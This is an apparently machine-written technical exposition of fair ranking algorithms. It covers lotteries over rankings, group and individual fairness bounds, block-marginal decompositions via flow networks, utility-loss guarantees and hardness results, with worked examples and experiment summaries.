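A matrix satisfies the program's conditions if and only if it is the marginal matrix of some lottery that meets the group bounds in expectation and also meets the individual bounds. The marginals of any such lottery satisfy the conditions because expectation is linear. Conversely, if a matrix satisfies the conditions, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem provides a lottery with those marginals. The program's optimal value is therefore exactly the highest average utility that any such lottery can achieve. As long as the platform cares only about averages, it can optimize over 2,000 variables instead of 10³⁹ rankings.

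The matrix D is enough to check individual bounds, because they constrain only marginal probabilities. If D gives a2 a 25% chance of being on the first page, so does every lottery with that matrix. Group bounds are sometimes meant to hold on each page that a recruiter sees, but a matrix that satisfies them guarantees them only on average over the lottery. Singh and Joachims state that their rankings satisfy the fairness conditions only in expectation.

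That may be good enough for a platform that answers thousands of similar searches, since the excess of men on some pages balances the excess of women on others. But a recruiter who searches once sees only one page, and repeating the search won't help if the platform ties the random draw to the user's identity. Gorantla and colleagues add that the law may require every ranking used in recruiting to be fair.

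### The same matrix with fair and unfair lotteries

When the guaranteed chance of being in the first block is 50%, the program returns the following matrix, which I'll call M here only as a label:

| M | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The marginals of group A in the first block sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the same is true of group B and of the second block, so M satisfies the group bounds on average. Here are two lotteries with these marginals, each a coin toss between two orders:

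| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Members of group A in the first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fair | a1, b2, b1, a2 | b1, a2, a1, b2 | 1 or 1 |
| Never fair | a1, a2, b1, b2 | b1, b2, a1, a2 | 2 or 0 |

In both lotteries, a1 is first half the time and third half the time, and each of the other candidates also has the same probability of being in each position. Both lotteries have an average utility of 16.68. But every ranking in one lottery meets the bounds, and no ranking in the other does. Mixing the two can give any probability of a fair ranking from 0 to 100% without changing the matrix M. All these lotteries are identical in the linear program, because its only variables are the entries of M.

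The decomposition procedure doesn't distinguish between them either, since it accepts any ranking that uses positive entries. Suppose the software goes through the candidates in the order a1, a2, b1, b2 and gives each the highest position still open to it. The first ranking it produces is a1, a2, b1, b2, which leaves b1, b2, a1, a2 as the second. A platform that had asked for one member of each group on every page would never show a page with both groups.

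The same problem arises in the economics of dividing goods. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) describes two people who share four objects and rank them alike. Each person is to get each object with probability one half. A lottery can achieve this by giving one person the two best objects and the other the two worst, or by always giving each person one of the two best. The paper rules out the first kind of lottery by requiring each person to get exactly one of the two best objects. *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment* (2026) treats the choice among decompositions as a separate fairness question.

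### How far single rankings stray from the average

Gorantla and colleagues write that when a lottery meets a group's bounds only in expectation, the number of its members in the top k positions typically has a standard deviation of about √k, or about three people on a page of ten. They cite a theorem by Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, but the randomness in that theorem comes from uncertainty about who belongs to which group, not from a lottery over rankings. For a lottery, the marginals alone don't determine the deviation. Different lotteries with the marginals M can have a deviation of zero or one as large as a block of two allows.

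If the group at each position behaves like an independent coin toss, the number of people from a group in k positions typically deviates from its target by order √k. With a target of half, the standard deviation is √k/2, which is about 1.6 people on a page of ten and 5 people in a list of 100. That is 32% of the target for the page and 10% for the list, so the relative deviation is larger on shorter pages.

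If the recruiter wants three to seven women on every page of ten, coin tosses would break the bounds on 11% of pages. Over ten independent pages, the chance that at least one breaks them is 69%. If the bounds require exactly five women, three pages in four would fail. Real lotteries from a linear program could do better or worse than coin tosses, but these figures show roughly how little meeting the bounds on average guarantees about a single page.

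### A matrix with no fair lottery

With M, a more careful decomposition would solve the problem. For other matrices, no decomposition can. Gorantla and colleagues give an example, which looks like this with the candidates of the running example:

| N | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
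| b2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

N is M with the entries of b1 and b2 swapped in the second block. The swap doesn't change the group averages, so N also satisfies the program's group bounds. But only two rankings fit N's positive entries. If a1 is first, b1 must be fourth, so a2 is second and b2 third. If a1 is third, b2 must be second, a2 fourth and b1 first. The only lottery with these marginals therefore draws (a1, a2, b2, b1) or (b1, b2, a1, a2) with equal probability. Neither ranking meets the bounds, because each puts two members of the same group in the first block.

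N is one of the fractional corners that group bounds can create. It is the midpoint of the line segment between two rankings, so it would not be a corner without the bounds. Everywhere else on that segment, the average number of members of group A in the first block is above or below one, so the group bounds exclude every point on it except N.

N isn optimal for the program in this small example, because M gives everyone the same chance of being in each block and has a higher average utility, 16.68 against 16.55. But Gorantla and colleagues prove that in some cases the program's only optimal solution is a matrix with no fair lottery. A platform that requires every ranking to be fair then can't achieve the program's optimal value. That value is still useful as an upper bound on the average utility of any lottery of fair rankings, since every such lottery satisfies the program's conditions.

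Budish and colleagues give a general condition under which this can happen. Each constraint in the program limits the sum of a set of cells in the table, such as a row, a column or the rectangle formed by a group and a block. Two sets are compatible if they don't overlap or if one contains the other. If all the sets can be sorted into two families in which every two sets are compatible, then any table that meets whole-number limits on those sets can be produced by a lottery that meets them in every draw. The ordinary Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem is the case with all rows in one family and all columns in the other.

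Group bounds on blocks break this pattern. The rectangle for group A and the first block shares two cells with the row of a1, but each also has cells that the other lacks, so they can't be in the same family. The rectangle and the column of position 1 conflict in the same way, as do the row and the column, so the three sets can't fit into two families. Budish and colleagues prove that whenever a table has conditions on all its rows and columns and the sets can't be sorted into two families, there is a matrix with no suitable lottery for some whole-number limits.

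Quotas for school places avoid this difficulty. A school is a single column of the table, however many pupils it takes, so a limit on one group's places there covers only part of that column. A page of search results takes up several columns because its positions are worth different amounts.

### Why choosing the best decomposition is hard

A platform could keep the program's matrix and search for the lottery most likely to draw a fair ranking. For M, this would find the lottery that is always fair, and for N it would at least show that the chance is zero. Gorantla and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, and even deciding whether the chance is above zero is hard.

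The proof first simplifies that last question. For a square matrix, a fair ranking can have a positive chance exactly when some fair ranking uses only positive entries. If such a ranking exists, the platform can give it a small probability and subtract that probability from each entry the ranking uses. The rows and columns of the remainder still have equal sums, so the remainder also decomposes into rankings. Conversely, a ranking that uses a zero entry can never be drawn, because its probability would make that entry positive.

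Gorantla and colleagues show that a fast way to find such a ranking would solve a problem known to be NP-hard. In this problem, people and jobs alternate around a ring, and each person can take only one of the two neighbouring jobs. Certain matches are paired, so either both happen or neither does. The problem is to decide whether a given number of matches is possible. The proof translates each pair of matches into extra items and positions, along with two groups and two blocks, and requires each of those blocks to hold exactly one member of its group.

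The number of groups in this construction grows with the number of couples, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method for two groups, which is the case many platforms care about. The proof also applies only if the platform insists on the exact matrix the program returned. Gorantla and colleagues drop that requirement. They keep each item's probability of being in each block but let its probabilities of being at each position within the block change.

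## Assigning items to blocks so that every ranking meets the bounds

Group bounds and individual bounds depend only on which block each item is in. The order of the items inside a block affects utility but none of the bounds. Gorantla and colleagues therefore replace the marginal matrix D with a smaller table, the block marginals, which has one column for each block instead of one for each position. Its entry for item i and block j is

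B(i, j) = Σ D(i, t),

where the sum runs over the positions t in block j. This is the probability that item i appears in block j.

In the previous section, the matrix M had a lottery of fair rankings and N did not, even though both have the same block marginals, with every entry equal to ½. N fails only because of its exact positions inside each block, which the algorithm does not preserve.

### The four steps

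1. Solve the linear program from the previous section to get D.
2. Add up the entries of D within each block to get B.
3. Write B as a weighted average of assignments that each meet the group bounds. An assignment says which items are in which block, but not in what order.
4. Sort the items in each block by utility, which turns every assignment into a ranking. Then draw one of these rankings, using the assignments' weights as probabilities.

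Step 2 keeps everything that the bounds need. A group's average count in a block is the sum of its members' entries in that column of B, and an item's chance of being in the block is a single entry. Step 3 reproduces B exactly, so every item keeps its chance of being in each block. Step 4 only reorders items within a page, so no group's count changes. (It does mean that the weaker of two candidates on the same page is always listed lower.)

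Step 3 is the one that needs a proof, because the same kind of decomposition is impossible for N.

### Why a fair decomposition always exists

A flow network consists of nodes joined by arrows, called arcs. Each arc has a minimum and a maximum amount that can flow along it, and at every node between the source and the sink, the inflow must equal the outflow. For block marginals, each item is one unit of flow on its way from the source to the sink:

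| Arc | Limits | What the flow on it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Source to item i | Exactly 1 | Item i goes to one block |
| Item i to its group's node for block j | 0 to 1 | B(i, j) |
| Node for group l in block j to block j | L(j, l) to U(j, l) | Group l's count in block j |
| Block j to sink | Exactly the size of block j | All positions are filled |

If there are more items than positions, an extra block without group bounds takes the items that the platform doesn't show.

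The flows in this network are exactly the tables B that meet the group bounds on average. If every arc carries a whole number, each item goes to exactly one block and every group's count lies within its bounds, so the flow is a fair assignment. It remains to show that every corner of the region of flows has a whole number on every arc.

If an arc in a flow carries a fraction, it must lie between two inner nodes, because the arcs at the source and the sink carry whole numbers. At each end, at least one other arc must also carry a fraction, or the inflow and outflow could not balance. So a path along fractional arcs, ignoring their direction, can always be extended. Since the network is finite, the path must return to a node it has already visited, which closes a loop.

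Adding a small amount to the flow on every arc that points along the loop, and subtracting the same amount from every arc that points against it, keeps all nodes balanced. The new flow also stays within the limits, because the limits are whole numbers and each fractional flow in the loop lies strictly between them. Swapping the additions and subtractions gives another valid flow. The original flow is the midpoint of these two, so it isn't a corner.

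Every corner is therefore a fair assignment, and every point of a bounded region is a weighted average of its corners, so step 3 always succeeds.

In the running example, one loop goes from a1 to group A's node for the first block, then to a2, then to group A's node for the second block and back to a1. Each of its four arcs carries a flow of ½. Pushing ½ around the loop in one direction puts a1 in the first block and a2 in the second, and pushing it in the other direction swaps them. Group B has a similar loop that also gives two choices, so there are four fair assignments.

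The same proof doesn't work for a table of positions. A network could send items through a group's node for a block and then on to separate positions, but units from different items merge at that node. The flow would show which group holds each position and which items are in the block, but not each item's position, which utility depends on.

Adding up the marginals within each page also ensures that the sets meet the condition Budish and colleagues gave. Each page is now a single column of the table, like a school, so the rows form one family of compatible sets and the columns and their parts form the other. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022), a paper on dividing goods among people with unequal claims, restates their theorem and adds that the decomposition takes strongly polynomial time, so the number of steps depends on the size of the table and not on the numbers in it.

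The linear program is therefore an exact test for fairness, though not for utility. It has a solution if and only if some lottery meets the individual bounds and draws only rankings that meet the group bounds. A platform that requires every ranking to meet the group bounds can thus give candidates the same chances of being on each page as one that requires the rankings to meet them only on average.

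### A lemma that claims too much

For this step, Gorantla and colleagues use a lemma from a paper on matching instead of a flow network, and they mention that other proofs are possible. The lemma is false as they state it, because it allows whole-number limits on an item's total over any set of blocks. Suppose there are three blocks, and an item's total over any two of them can be at most 1. Then (½, ½, ½) is a corner, because it is the only point where all three pairwise totals equal 1.

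The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, because a ranking needs only one limit of this kind, on the item's total over all blocks, and the arc from the source to the item enforces it.

*Individual Fairness under Varied Notions of Group Fairness in Bipartite Matching* (Panda, Louis and Nimbhorkar, 2024), the later version of the matching paper, studies how to assign items to platforms, such as pupils to schools. Each platform limits how many members of each group it takes, and each item must have at least a given chance of getting one of its preferred platforms. If the groups are disjoint, the paper's algorithm either finds a lottery over assignments that always meet the group limits or reports that no such lottery exists. The lemma in this version does not limit the sum of an item's probabilities over all platforms, so by itself it would let a candidate appear on two pages. The flow proof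 rules this out for rankings.

### Finding the assignments

Panda and colleagues also give a procedure for the decomposition. It works for rankings as long as every assignment it uses puts each item in exactly one block:

1. For each group and block, round the average count down and up, and use the results as temporary bounds.
2. Find an assignment that meets the temporary bounds and uses only positive entries of the table.
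3. Give the assignment the largest weight that keeps the rest of the table within the temporary bounds.
4. Subtract it, rescale the rest so that every item's total is 1 again, and repeat.

Suppose a page has 4.3 women on average and the first assignment puts five there. That assignment's weight can be at most 0.3, because otherwise the rest of the lottery would average fewer than four. If it gets the full 0.3, the rest averages exactly four, and every later assignment has four women on the page. Each round either empties an entry of the table or turns an average count into a whole number, and neither change is undone. With 100 candidates, two groups, two pages and a block for those left out, the table has 300 entries and six counts, so the procedure ends after at most 306 rounds.

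The temporary bounds make the rankings meet tighter limits than the platform set. Even if the platform allows three to seven women on this page, there will always be four or five. In general, every group's count is its average rounded down or up. *Federated Assemblies* (2024) uses the same property, which holds for any sets that fit into two families.

### Nested groups and crossing groups

The network still works if some groups lie inside others. For example, a platform might require at least three women on each page of ten, including at least one Black woman. A Black woman's unit of flow first passes through the node for Black women on that page and then through the node for all women, while other women's units go straight to the second node. Each arc still has whole-number limits, so the same proof applies. *Assignment Mechanisms under Distributional Constraints* (2018) uses the same reduction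 to assign students to schools under nested limits.

However, the platform could not also set bounds for all Black candidates, because that group and the group of women cross, meaning that they overlap but neither contains the other. A Black woman would have to count towards both groups, but her unit of flow can't take two routes at once. Sending it through one group's node and then the other's doesn't help, because units can't be told apart after they pass through the first node.

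Crossing groups can also make a fair decomposition impossible. Suppose there are two pages with two positions each, and the first page may contain at most one speaker of each foreign language. There are four candidates:

| Candidate | Languages | Chance of being on the first page |
|---|---|---|
| x | French, German | ½ |
| y | German, Spanish | ½ |
| z | Spanish, French | ½ |
| w | None | ½ |

Each language has two speakers, so its average count on the first page is 1 and the bounds hold on average. But any two of x, y and z share a language, so the first page can contain only one of them. The other position must always go to w, so w can't have a 50% chance of being on the first page.

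Rewriting the bounds solves the problem in this case. The three language limits together allow at most one of x, y and z on the page, so the platform can state them as a single limit on a group of all three. The table above then breaks the bounds even on average, because the three chances sum to 1.5, and the flow proof applies to any table that meets the bounds on average. Such a rewriting isn't always possible. *Random Matching with Minimums* (2026) proves that, for the constraints it studies, no set of upper limits satisfies the two-family condition.

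For crossing groups in general, where even finding one fair assignment can be NP-hard, Panda and colleagues give approximation algorithms that handle only upper bounds. One of them meets every group bound in every assignment but divides everyone's chances by a common factor, up to a small error. They tested it on requests by Amazon employees for access to company resources, with employees grouped by type of job. For one sample of 1,000 requests, the proven limit on the factor was 191 and the actual factor was about 5.4, so the lottery made less than a fifth of the matches that the linear program allowed. A ranking can't leave four fifths of its positions empty, so this method is of little use for search pages.

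### The same block marginals with different utilities

The bounds hold whichever assignments step 3 finds, but the utility depends on them. With the 50% guarantee, the four fair assignments in the running example give these rankings:

| First block | Second block | Ranking after sorting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b2 | b1, a2 | a1, b2, b1, a2 | 17.39 |
| b1, a2 | a1, b2 | b1, a2, a1, b2 | 15.98 |
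| a1, b1 | b2, a2 | a1, b1, b2, a2 | 17.91 |
| b2, a2 | a1, b1 | b2, a2, a1, b1 | 13.71 |

A coin toss between the first two rankings is the always-fair lottery from the previous section, and it keeps the linear program's average utility of 16.68. A coin toss between the last two has the same block marginals but an average utility of 15.81, about 5% less.

In the second lottery, b1 always shares a page with a1 and comes second, while b2 always shares a page with a2 and comes first. So b2 gets the better positions despite having half the utility of b1. Compared with the first lottery, b1 and b2 have swapped places, which lowers utility by (8 − 4) × (0.75 − 0.531) ≈ 0.88.

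Gorantla and colleagues accept any valid decomposition, but the procedure above can easily find one with low utility. With the 25% guarantee, a1 and b1 each have a 75% chance of being in the first block. If the procedure starts with the assignment that puts both there, it gives that assignment the largest possible weight, 75%, and the remaining 25% goes to the assignment with a2 and b2 in the first block. The average utility is then 16.86, compared with 17.30 for the linear program. Since all valid decompositions meet the same bounds, a platform could compute several and keep the one with the highest utility.

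### How much utility the algorithm can lose

The proof of the utility guarantee goes block by block. Let S(j) be the average total utility of the items in block j, which is the sum of u(i) × B(i, j) over all items i. S(j) is the same for the linear program's solution and the final lottery because both have the same block marginals.

The linear program's solution gets at most S(j) times the discount of the block's first position, because no position in the block has a larger discount. The final lottery gets at least S(j) times the block's average discount, because sorting pairs the highest utilities with the largest discounts, which gives at least as much as spreading the utility evenly over the positions. For example, a1 and b2 in the first block contribute 10 × 1 + 4 × 0.631 ≈ 12.52, while 14 times the average discount of 0.815 is 11.42.

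So in each block, the lottery keeps at least the ratio of the average discount to the first discount. With equal blocks of k positions and the logarithmic discount, this ratio is lowest for the first block. Overall, the lottery therefore keeps at least

(v(1) + v(2) + … + v(k)) / (k × v(1))

of the linear program's value. No lottery of fair rankings can exceed that value, so the same guarantee holds relative to the best such lottery.

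| Positions per block | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.908 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.454 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 0.352 | 0.903 |

For pages of ten, the guarantee alone would allow the platform to lose more than half of the utility. Nearly all the risk is on the first page, where the discount falls from 1 to 0.289. On the second page it falls only from 0.279 to 0.228, so the order there matters much less.

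Gorantla and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm loses as much as the guarantee allows. There are two good items with utility 1, two items with utility 0, and two blocks of two positions. Only the top position in the ranking has value, and each item must be in each block half the time. The best lottery always puts one good item in each block, so a good item can take the top position every time and the average utility is 1. But the algorithm might put both good items in the first block half the time and both in the second block the other half. The average utility is then ½, which is the guaranteed share when the second position is worth nothing.

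The guarantee improves if the utilities are closer together. Let α be the share from the formula above, and suppose the best item is worth 1 + Δ times as much as the worst. The lottery then keeps at least

(1 + Δ) / (1 + Δ/α).

For pages of ten, this is 90% if the best item is worth 10% more than the worst, but only 62% if it is worth twice as much.

The proof also suggests that a platform could leave positions out of the linear program and choose B directly, weighting each item's utility by the average discount of its block. The worst-case guarantee would be the same, because the proof uses only the average discount to bound the final lottery from below. With 100 candidates and two pages of ten, this program would have 200 variables instead of 2,000. It might produce worse block marginals in practice, because it ignores the differences between positions on the same page.

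### Experiments on synthetic data, images and chess players

Gorantla and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets, each with two blocks in the main experiments:

| Data | Items | Positions | Positions per block | Groups | Guaranteed share of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 35% |
| Images | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 45% |
| Chess players | 400 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 49% |

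In the synthetic data, 60% of the items belong to a majority group with an average utility of 0.7, and the minority's average is 0.35. The images come from Google searches for 41 occupations in which more than 80% of the pictured people appeared to be of one gender. They are grouped by whether they match the majority gender for their occupation, and an image's utility depends on its original search rank. The chess data has the ratings of 3,251 players, grouped by gender and by whether they are White.

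The group bounds were only maximums. The strictest version gave every group an equal share of each block, and looser versions raised the maximum until it had no effect. For the individual bounds, Gorantla and colleagues treated each utility as an estimate with random error. They guaranteed each item a fraction of its probability of truly belonging in a block, with the fraction ranging from 0 to 1.

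They compared the algorithm with four others:

| Method | Group bounds | Individual bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by utility | Always broken | Average shortfall of at least 80% |
| Greedy algorithm of Celis and colleagues | Always met | Average shortfall of at least 80% |
| Linear program with individual bounds only | Almost always broken | Met |
| Linear program with both, then an ordinary decomposition | Sometimes broken when strict | Met |
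| The four-step algorithm | Always met | Met |

The large shortfalls occur when individual bounds apply. Sorting and the greedy algorithm each produce a single fixed ranking, so most candidates who should have had some chance of being in a block had none.

The fourth method is the most informative comparison because it solves the same linear program and differs only in how it turns the solution into rankings. Some of the rankings it drew violated the stricter group bounds, so fractional corners and careless decompositions cause violations on realistic data as well as in constructed examples such as N. The results followed the same pattern on synthetic data with three and four blocks.

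The four-step algorithm lost at most 6% of utility on any dataset. In their results, Gorantla and colleagues measure this loss against the other algorithms under the same constraints, but in their conclusion they measure it against unconstrained sorting. The first claim is safer to rely on, because the second is stronger: it would include the utility lost to the bounds themselves.

### Why the losses are so much smaller than the guarantee allows

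The loss is as large as the guarantee allows only when a few items hold nearly all the utility and the decomposition puts them on the same page, and neither condition is typical. Suppose 20 candidates have utilities 1 through 20, there are two pages of ten, and everyone must be on each page half the time. The linear program's value is about 84.8. A very lopsided decomposition puts the ten best candidates all on the first page half the time and all on the second page otherwise. Its average utility is about 79.4, which is a loss of 6.4%, compared with the 55% that the guarantee would allow.

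The range of utilities explains only part of this. In the image data, the best image has at most about 6.7 times the utility of the worst, which raises the guaranteed share for pages of ten only from 45% to 49%. It matters more that the utilities are spread over many items, so even a poor mix leaves good items near the top of each page.

The individual bounds probably help as well. When they follow the probability that an item truly belongs in a block, they push items with similar utilities towards the same block, and it then matters little which of them appear together. Gorantla and colleagues prove a version of this for utilities with random errors. If the expected utilities are spread evenly between 0 and S and the largest standard deviation of the errors is σ, the relative loss is at most of order

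(σ/S) × √(log m) + m^(−1/4),

up to further logarithmic factors, where m is the number of items. They suggest that if utilities are percentiles, so that S = 100, the lottery keeps at least 95% for any pool of up to ten billion items.

That figure leaves out the second term, which is large for small pools. With the constants from the proof, the second term is at least 8/m^(1/4), which exceeds 1 for any pool of fewer than 4,096 items. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a recruiter with a few hundred candidates, and the evidence that losses are small in that case comes from the experiments. None of the experiments used real recruiters' searches, and the loss could exceed 6% for a pool with two or three outstanding candidates.

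### Conflicting bounds and unreliable scores

If a platform's individual bounds conflict with its group bounds, the linear program has no solution. Panda and colleagues suggest multiplying all the guaranteed chances by the same factor, between 0 and 1, and using another linear program to find the largest factor that works. Suppose a page may have at most five women, and each of 20 women is guaranteed a 30% chance of appearing on it. They would need six positions on average, so the largest factor is 5/6 and the guarantee falls to 25%. Scaling doesn't help if the group bounds conflict with each other or the pool is too small to meet them.

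*Group Fair Matchings using Convex Cost Functions* (Panda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group bounds with penalties, so an assignment exists whenever the required total utility is attainable. Each platform's penalty can rise ever more steeply as a group's count moves away from a preferred range, and the goal is to minimize the total penalty while reaching the required utility. A search page with two women, for example, would be penalized instead of forbidden. For disjoint or nested groups, the algorithm runs in polynomial time using a flow network with several layers. But the method doesn't improve the guarantee for rankings. It returns one assignment, not a lottery, so it can't ensure that individuals have a chance of being on a page, and an item's utility depends on its platform, not its position there.

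A different method suits platforms that don't trust comparisons between groups. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) first randomly chooses how many of the top positions each group gets, within the bounds. It then randomly decides which positions go to which group, and fills each group's positions with its best members in order. Every ranking meets the bounds, and the method needs only a ranking within each group. However, it never places the lower-ranked of two nearly equal members of a group above the other. The four-step algorithm can do so by putting them on different pages, but it relies on comparing scores between groups to maximise utility.

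## Which versions can be solved exactly, and which are hard

The four-step algorithm meets every bound but can lose utility. A platform that sets only group bounds has an easier task because it needs just the single best ranking within those bounds, not a lottery. A fast algorithm can often find that ranking exactly. Whether this is possible depends on which stretches of the ranking have bounds, how the groups overlap, and how an item's value changes with its position.

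### The Monge condition

Number the items from best to worst, and let W(i, t) be the value of putting item i at position t. The values satisfy the Monge condition if, for any item i that is better than item i′ and any position t that is higher than position t′,

W(i, t) + W(i′, t′) ≥ W(i, t′) + W(i′, t).

In other words, giving the higher position to the better item never lowers the total. Celis and colleagues also require that no item loses value by moving up, and that a better item is worth at least as much as a worse one at every position.

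Discounted utilities pass this test. If W(i, t) = u(i) × v(t), the left side minus the right side is

(u(i) − u(i′)) × (v(t) − v(t′)),

and neither factor is negative. For a1 and b1 at positions 1 and 2, this is the 0.74 that the swap in the first section cost. Some other common measures also qualify, including Spearman's footrule, which adds up how far each item has moved from its place in the sorted order.

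### Maximums on every prefix

For prefix bounds, Celis and colleagues use the same kind of linear program, and its region can also have fractional corners. Their example has four items and a single bound, which allows at most one member of one group in the top two positions. Their fractional corner is the matrix N from earlier with the two groups swapped.

They prove that, despite such corners, the linear program always has an optimal solution that is an actual ranking if there are only maximums and the values satisfy the Monge condition. The proof improves a fractional matrix by small trades. In N, for example, a2 is at position 2 half the time and a1 is at position 3 half the time. Trading these places keeps group A's average count in every prefix the same and raises average utility from 16.55 to 17.07. A similar trade between b2 at position 2 and b1 at position 4 raises it to 17.47. After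 both trades, a1 and b1 share the top two positions equally, and a2 and b2 share the other two.

The remaining trades are between groups. When a1 takes over b1's half of position 1, group B's counts can only fall, so they stay within their maximums. Group A's average count in the top 1 rises from ½ to 1, which is allowed because a whole-number maximum that permits ½ must be at least 1. This trade and the matching one between b2 and a2 lead to the sorted order a1, b1, b2, a2, worth 17.91.

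Minimums block the second kind of trade, because moving b1 down could leave group B below its minimum. Celis and colleagues left open whether the linear program is still exact with both kinds of bound. Individual bounds can block both kinds of trade, since a trade may change someone's chance of being on a page.

If the bounds are all maximums, the platform doesn't need a linear program. It can fill the positions from the top, each time taking the best remaining item that breaks no maximum. Suppose a2 is worth 9 and the top two may include only one member of group A. The method takes a1, passes over a2 for b1, and then takes a2 and b2. At each position it compares only the best remaining member of each group, so the total time is proportional to the number of items plus the number of positions times the number of groups.

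This greedy method also handles minimums if there are just two groups, because "at least three women in the top ten" means "at most seven men". With three groups it can fail. If the top two must contain one item from B and one from C, but the best item belongs to A, the method takes that item and has one position left for two required items.

The greedy method can also fail on separate pages, even when the only bounds are maximums. For example, one woman and three men might have to fill two pages of two positions, with at most one man allowed on the second page. The woman has to go on the second page, but if she has the highest score, the greedy method puts her at the top of the first. Prefix maximums don't cause this problem, because a woman placed early counts towards every longer prefix.

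### Minimums and maximums together

For disjoint groups with both kinds of prefix bound, Celis and colleagues use a minimum-cost flow. In this problem, each arc of a flow network also has a cost per unit of flow, and the task is to send a given amount through the network at the lowest total cost.

Each group has a chain of links numbered from n down to 1, where n is the number of positions. Each item is one unit of flow that enters its group's chain at link n and leaves for position t after passing link t. The flow on link k is therefore the number of the group's members in the top k positions, so the platform can set the link's capacity to the maximum allowed there.

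For item i, link k has cost W(i, k + 1) − W(i, k), where W(i, n + 1) = 0. For a1, the costs of links 4 to 1 are −4.31, −0.69, −1.31 and −3.69, which sum to −10, the negative of a1's value at position 1. The total cost of reaching any position is likewise the negative of the item's value there, so the minimum-cost flow gives the most valuable ranking. To enforce a minimum of L members in the top k, the method subtracts a huge number from the cost of each of the first L units on link k. The minimum-cost flow then uses all of those units whenever some ranking can meet the bounds.

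As in the network for block marginals, the units representing a group's members merge, but here the Monge condition solves the problem. Under this condition, each link adds least to the objective when it carries the best items, so the network treats c units on a link as the group's c best members, in order. The best ranking uses exactly those members in that order. The method therefore can't guarantee a weaker candidate a chance of appearing.

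The running time grows roughly as n²m for m items, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Crossing groups and separate pages

When groups overlap, an item's type is the full set of groups it belongs to. Two genders and four ethnic groups make eight types. Within a type, the best ranking lists better items first, since swapping two items of the same type changes no group's count. To extend a partial ranking, the algorithm needs to track only how many items of each type it has placed. Celis and colleagues build a table of the best value for every combination of these counts, starting with short partial rankings and adding one position at a time.

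Crossing groups are tractable as long as there are few types. With 20 positions, eight types give about 3.1 million combinations, which is manageable, but five yes-or-no attributes make 32 types and about 10¹⁴ combinations, which is too many.

The same idea works for bounds on separate pages. The platform decides how many items of each type go on each page, takes the best remaining items of each type, and sorts each page by utility. For two groups and ten pages of ten, it compares only about 5,000 combinations of the number of women used so far and the number on the next page. With a few groups, a platform can therefore find the best single ranking within (L, U) exactly. It needs the four-step algorithm, with its possible loss of utility, only if the ranking must also satisfy individual bounds.

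### Three or more properties per item

With many types, even finding one ranking that meets the bounds can be computationally infeasible. Suppose each candidate speaks three foreign languages, and a list of n people may include at most one speaker of each language. Filling the list means finding n candidates, no two of whom share a language. This is hypergraph matching, which is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues use it to prove that deciding whether any ranking meets the maximums is NP-hard when items can have three or more properties. They leave the case of two properties open.

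A version with two properties is easy if every candidate has one gender and one ethnic group, and the limits apply only to a single shortlist as a whole. The gender limits then fit into one family of compatible sets and the ethnic group limits into the other, so the two-family condition holds. A lottery can therefore meet these limits in every draw whenever the candidates' chances meet them on average.

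The general problem remains hard even when small violations are allowed. Celis and colleagues prove that, for any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish bounds that some ranking can satisfy from bounds that every ranking violates somewhere by more than a factor of c. However, their construction gives items far more properties than real candidates have.

They also give a fast approximation algorithm for the case where the only limits are maximums. It goes through all pairs of an item and a position, most valuable first, and accepts each pair that breaks no rule. Each accepted pair rules out at most one pair in the best ranking with the same item, one with the same position and one for each of the item's properties. If items have at most Δ properties, the algorithm therefore achieves at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible utility, or a fifth for three properties. A second pass fills any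 positions left empty. It counts only the items it adds towards the maximums, so the final ranking can contain up to twice as many members of a group as the maximum allows.

Because the approximation can double a maximum, it can return ten men when at most five of the top ten may be men. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that doubling makes a maximum ineffective if it is already about half of the positions or more, but they expect smaller violations in practice.

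The approximation also assumes that, for every position k, at least n items belong only to groups whose maximums rise from the top k − 1 to the top k. Celis and colleagues consider this nearly always true when items far outnumber positions. However, it fails if men and women may each fill at most half of every prefix, rounded up. Both maximums are then 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on. Neither rises at position 2, so no candidate qualifies there, however large the pool.

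Ties can cause the same difficulty in a problem that looks simpler. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) considers an admissions officer who weights grades and test scores so that the top k applicants meet bounds for several groups, which may overlap. Without ties, the officer can check a set of weights by counting the members of each group in the top k. If many applicants tie for the last places, the officer has to choose among them, and finding a selection that meets all the bounds can be as hard as the language problem. Cai proves that with many groups, finding fair weights is NP-hard even if there are only two scores.

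### One shortlist with any values

The Monge condition is unnecessary if the platform ranks only k items and sets bounds only on those k as a whole. *Fairness in Aggregation* proves that the constraint matrix of this linear program is totally unimodular, which means that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. If the bounds are whole numbers, every corner of the feasible region therefore has whole-number entries, as it does for rankings without group bounds.

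The proof uses a known test, which requires that any selection of constraints can be divided between two sides so that the sums of each variable's coefficients on the two sides differ by at most 1. Apart from details that the paper deals with separately, the variable D(i, t) appears in three constraints, one each for its position, item and group. The proof puts the selected group constraints on the left and the selected position constraints on the right. A selected item constraint goes on the right if the constraint for its group is also selected, and otherwise on the left. If all three of a variable's constraints are selected, they split one against two, and if two are selected, they split one against one.

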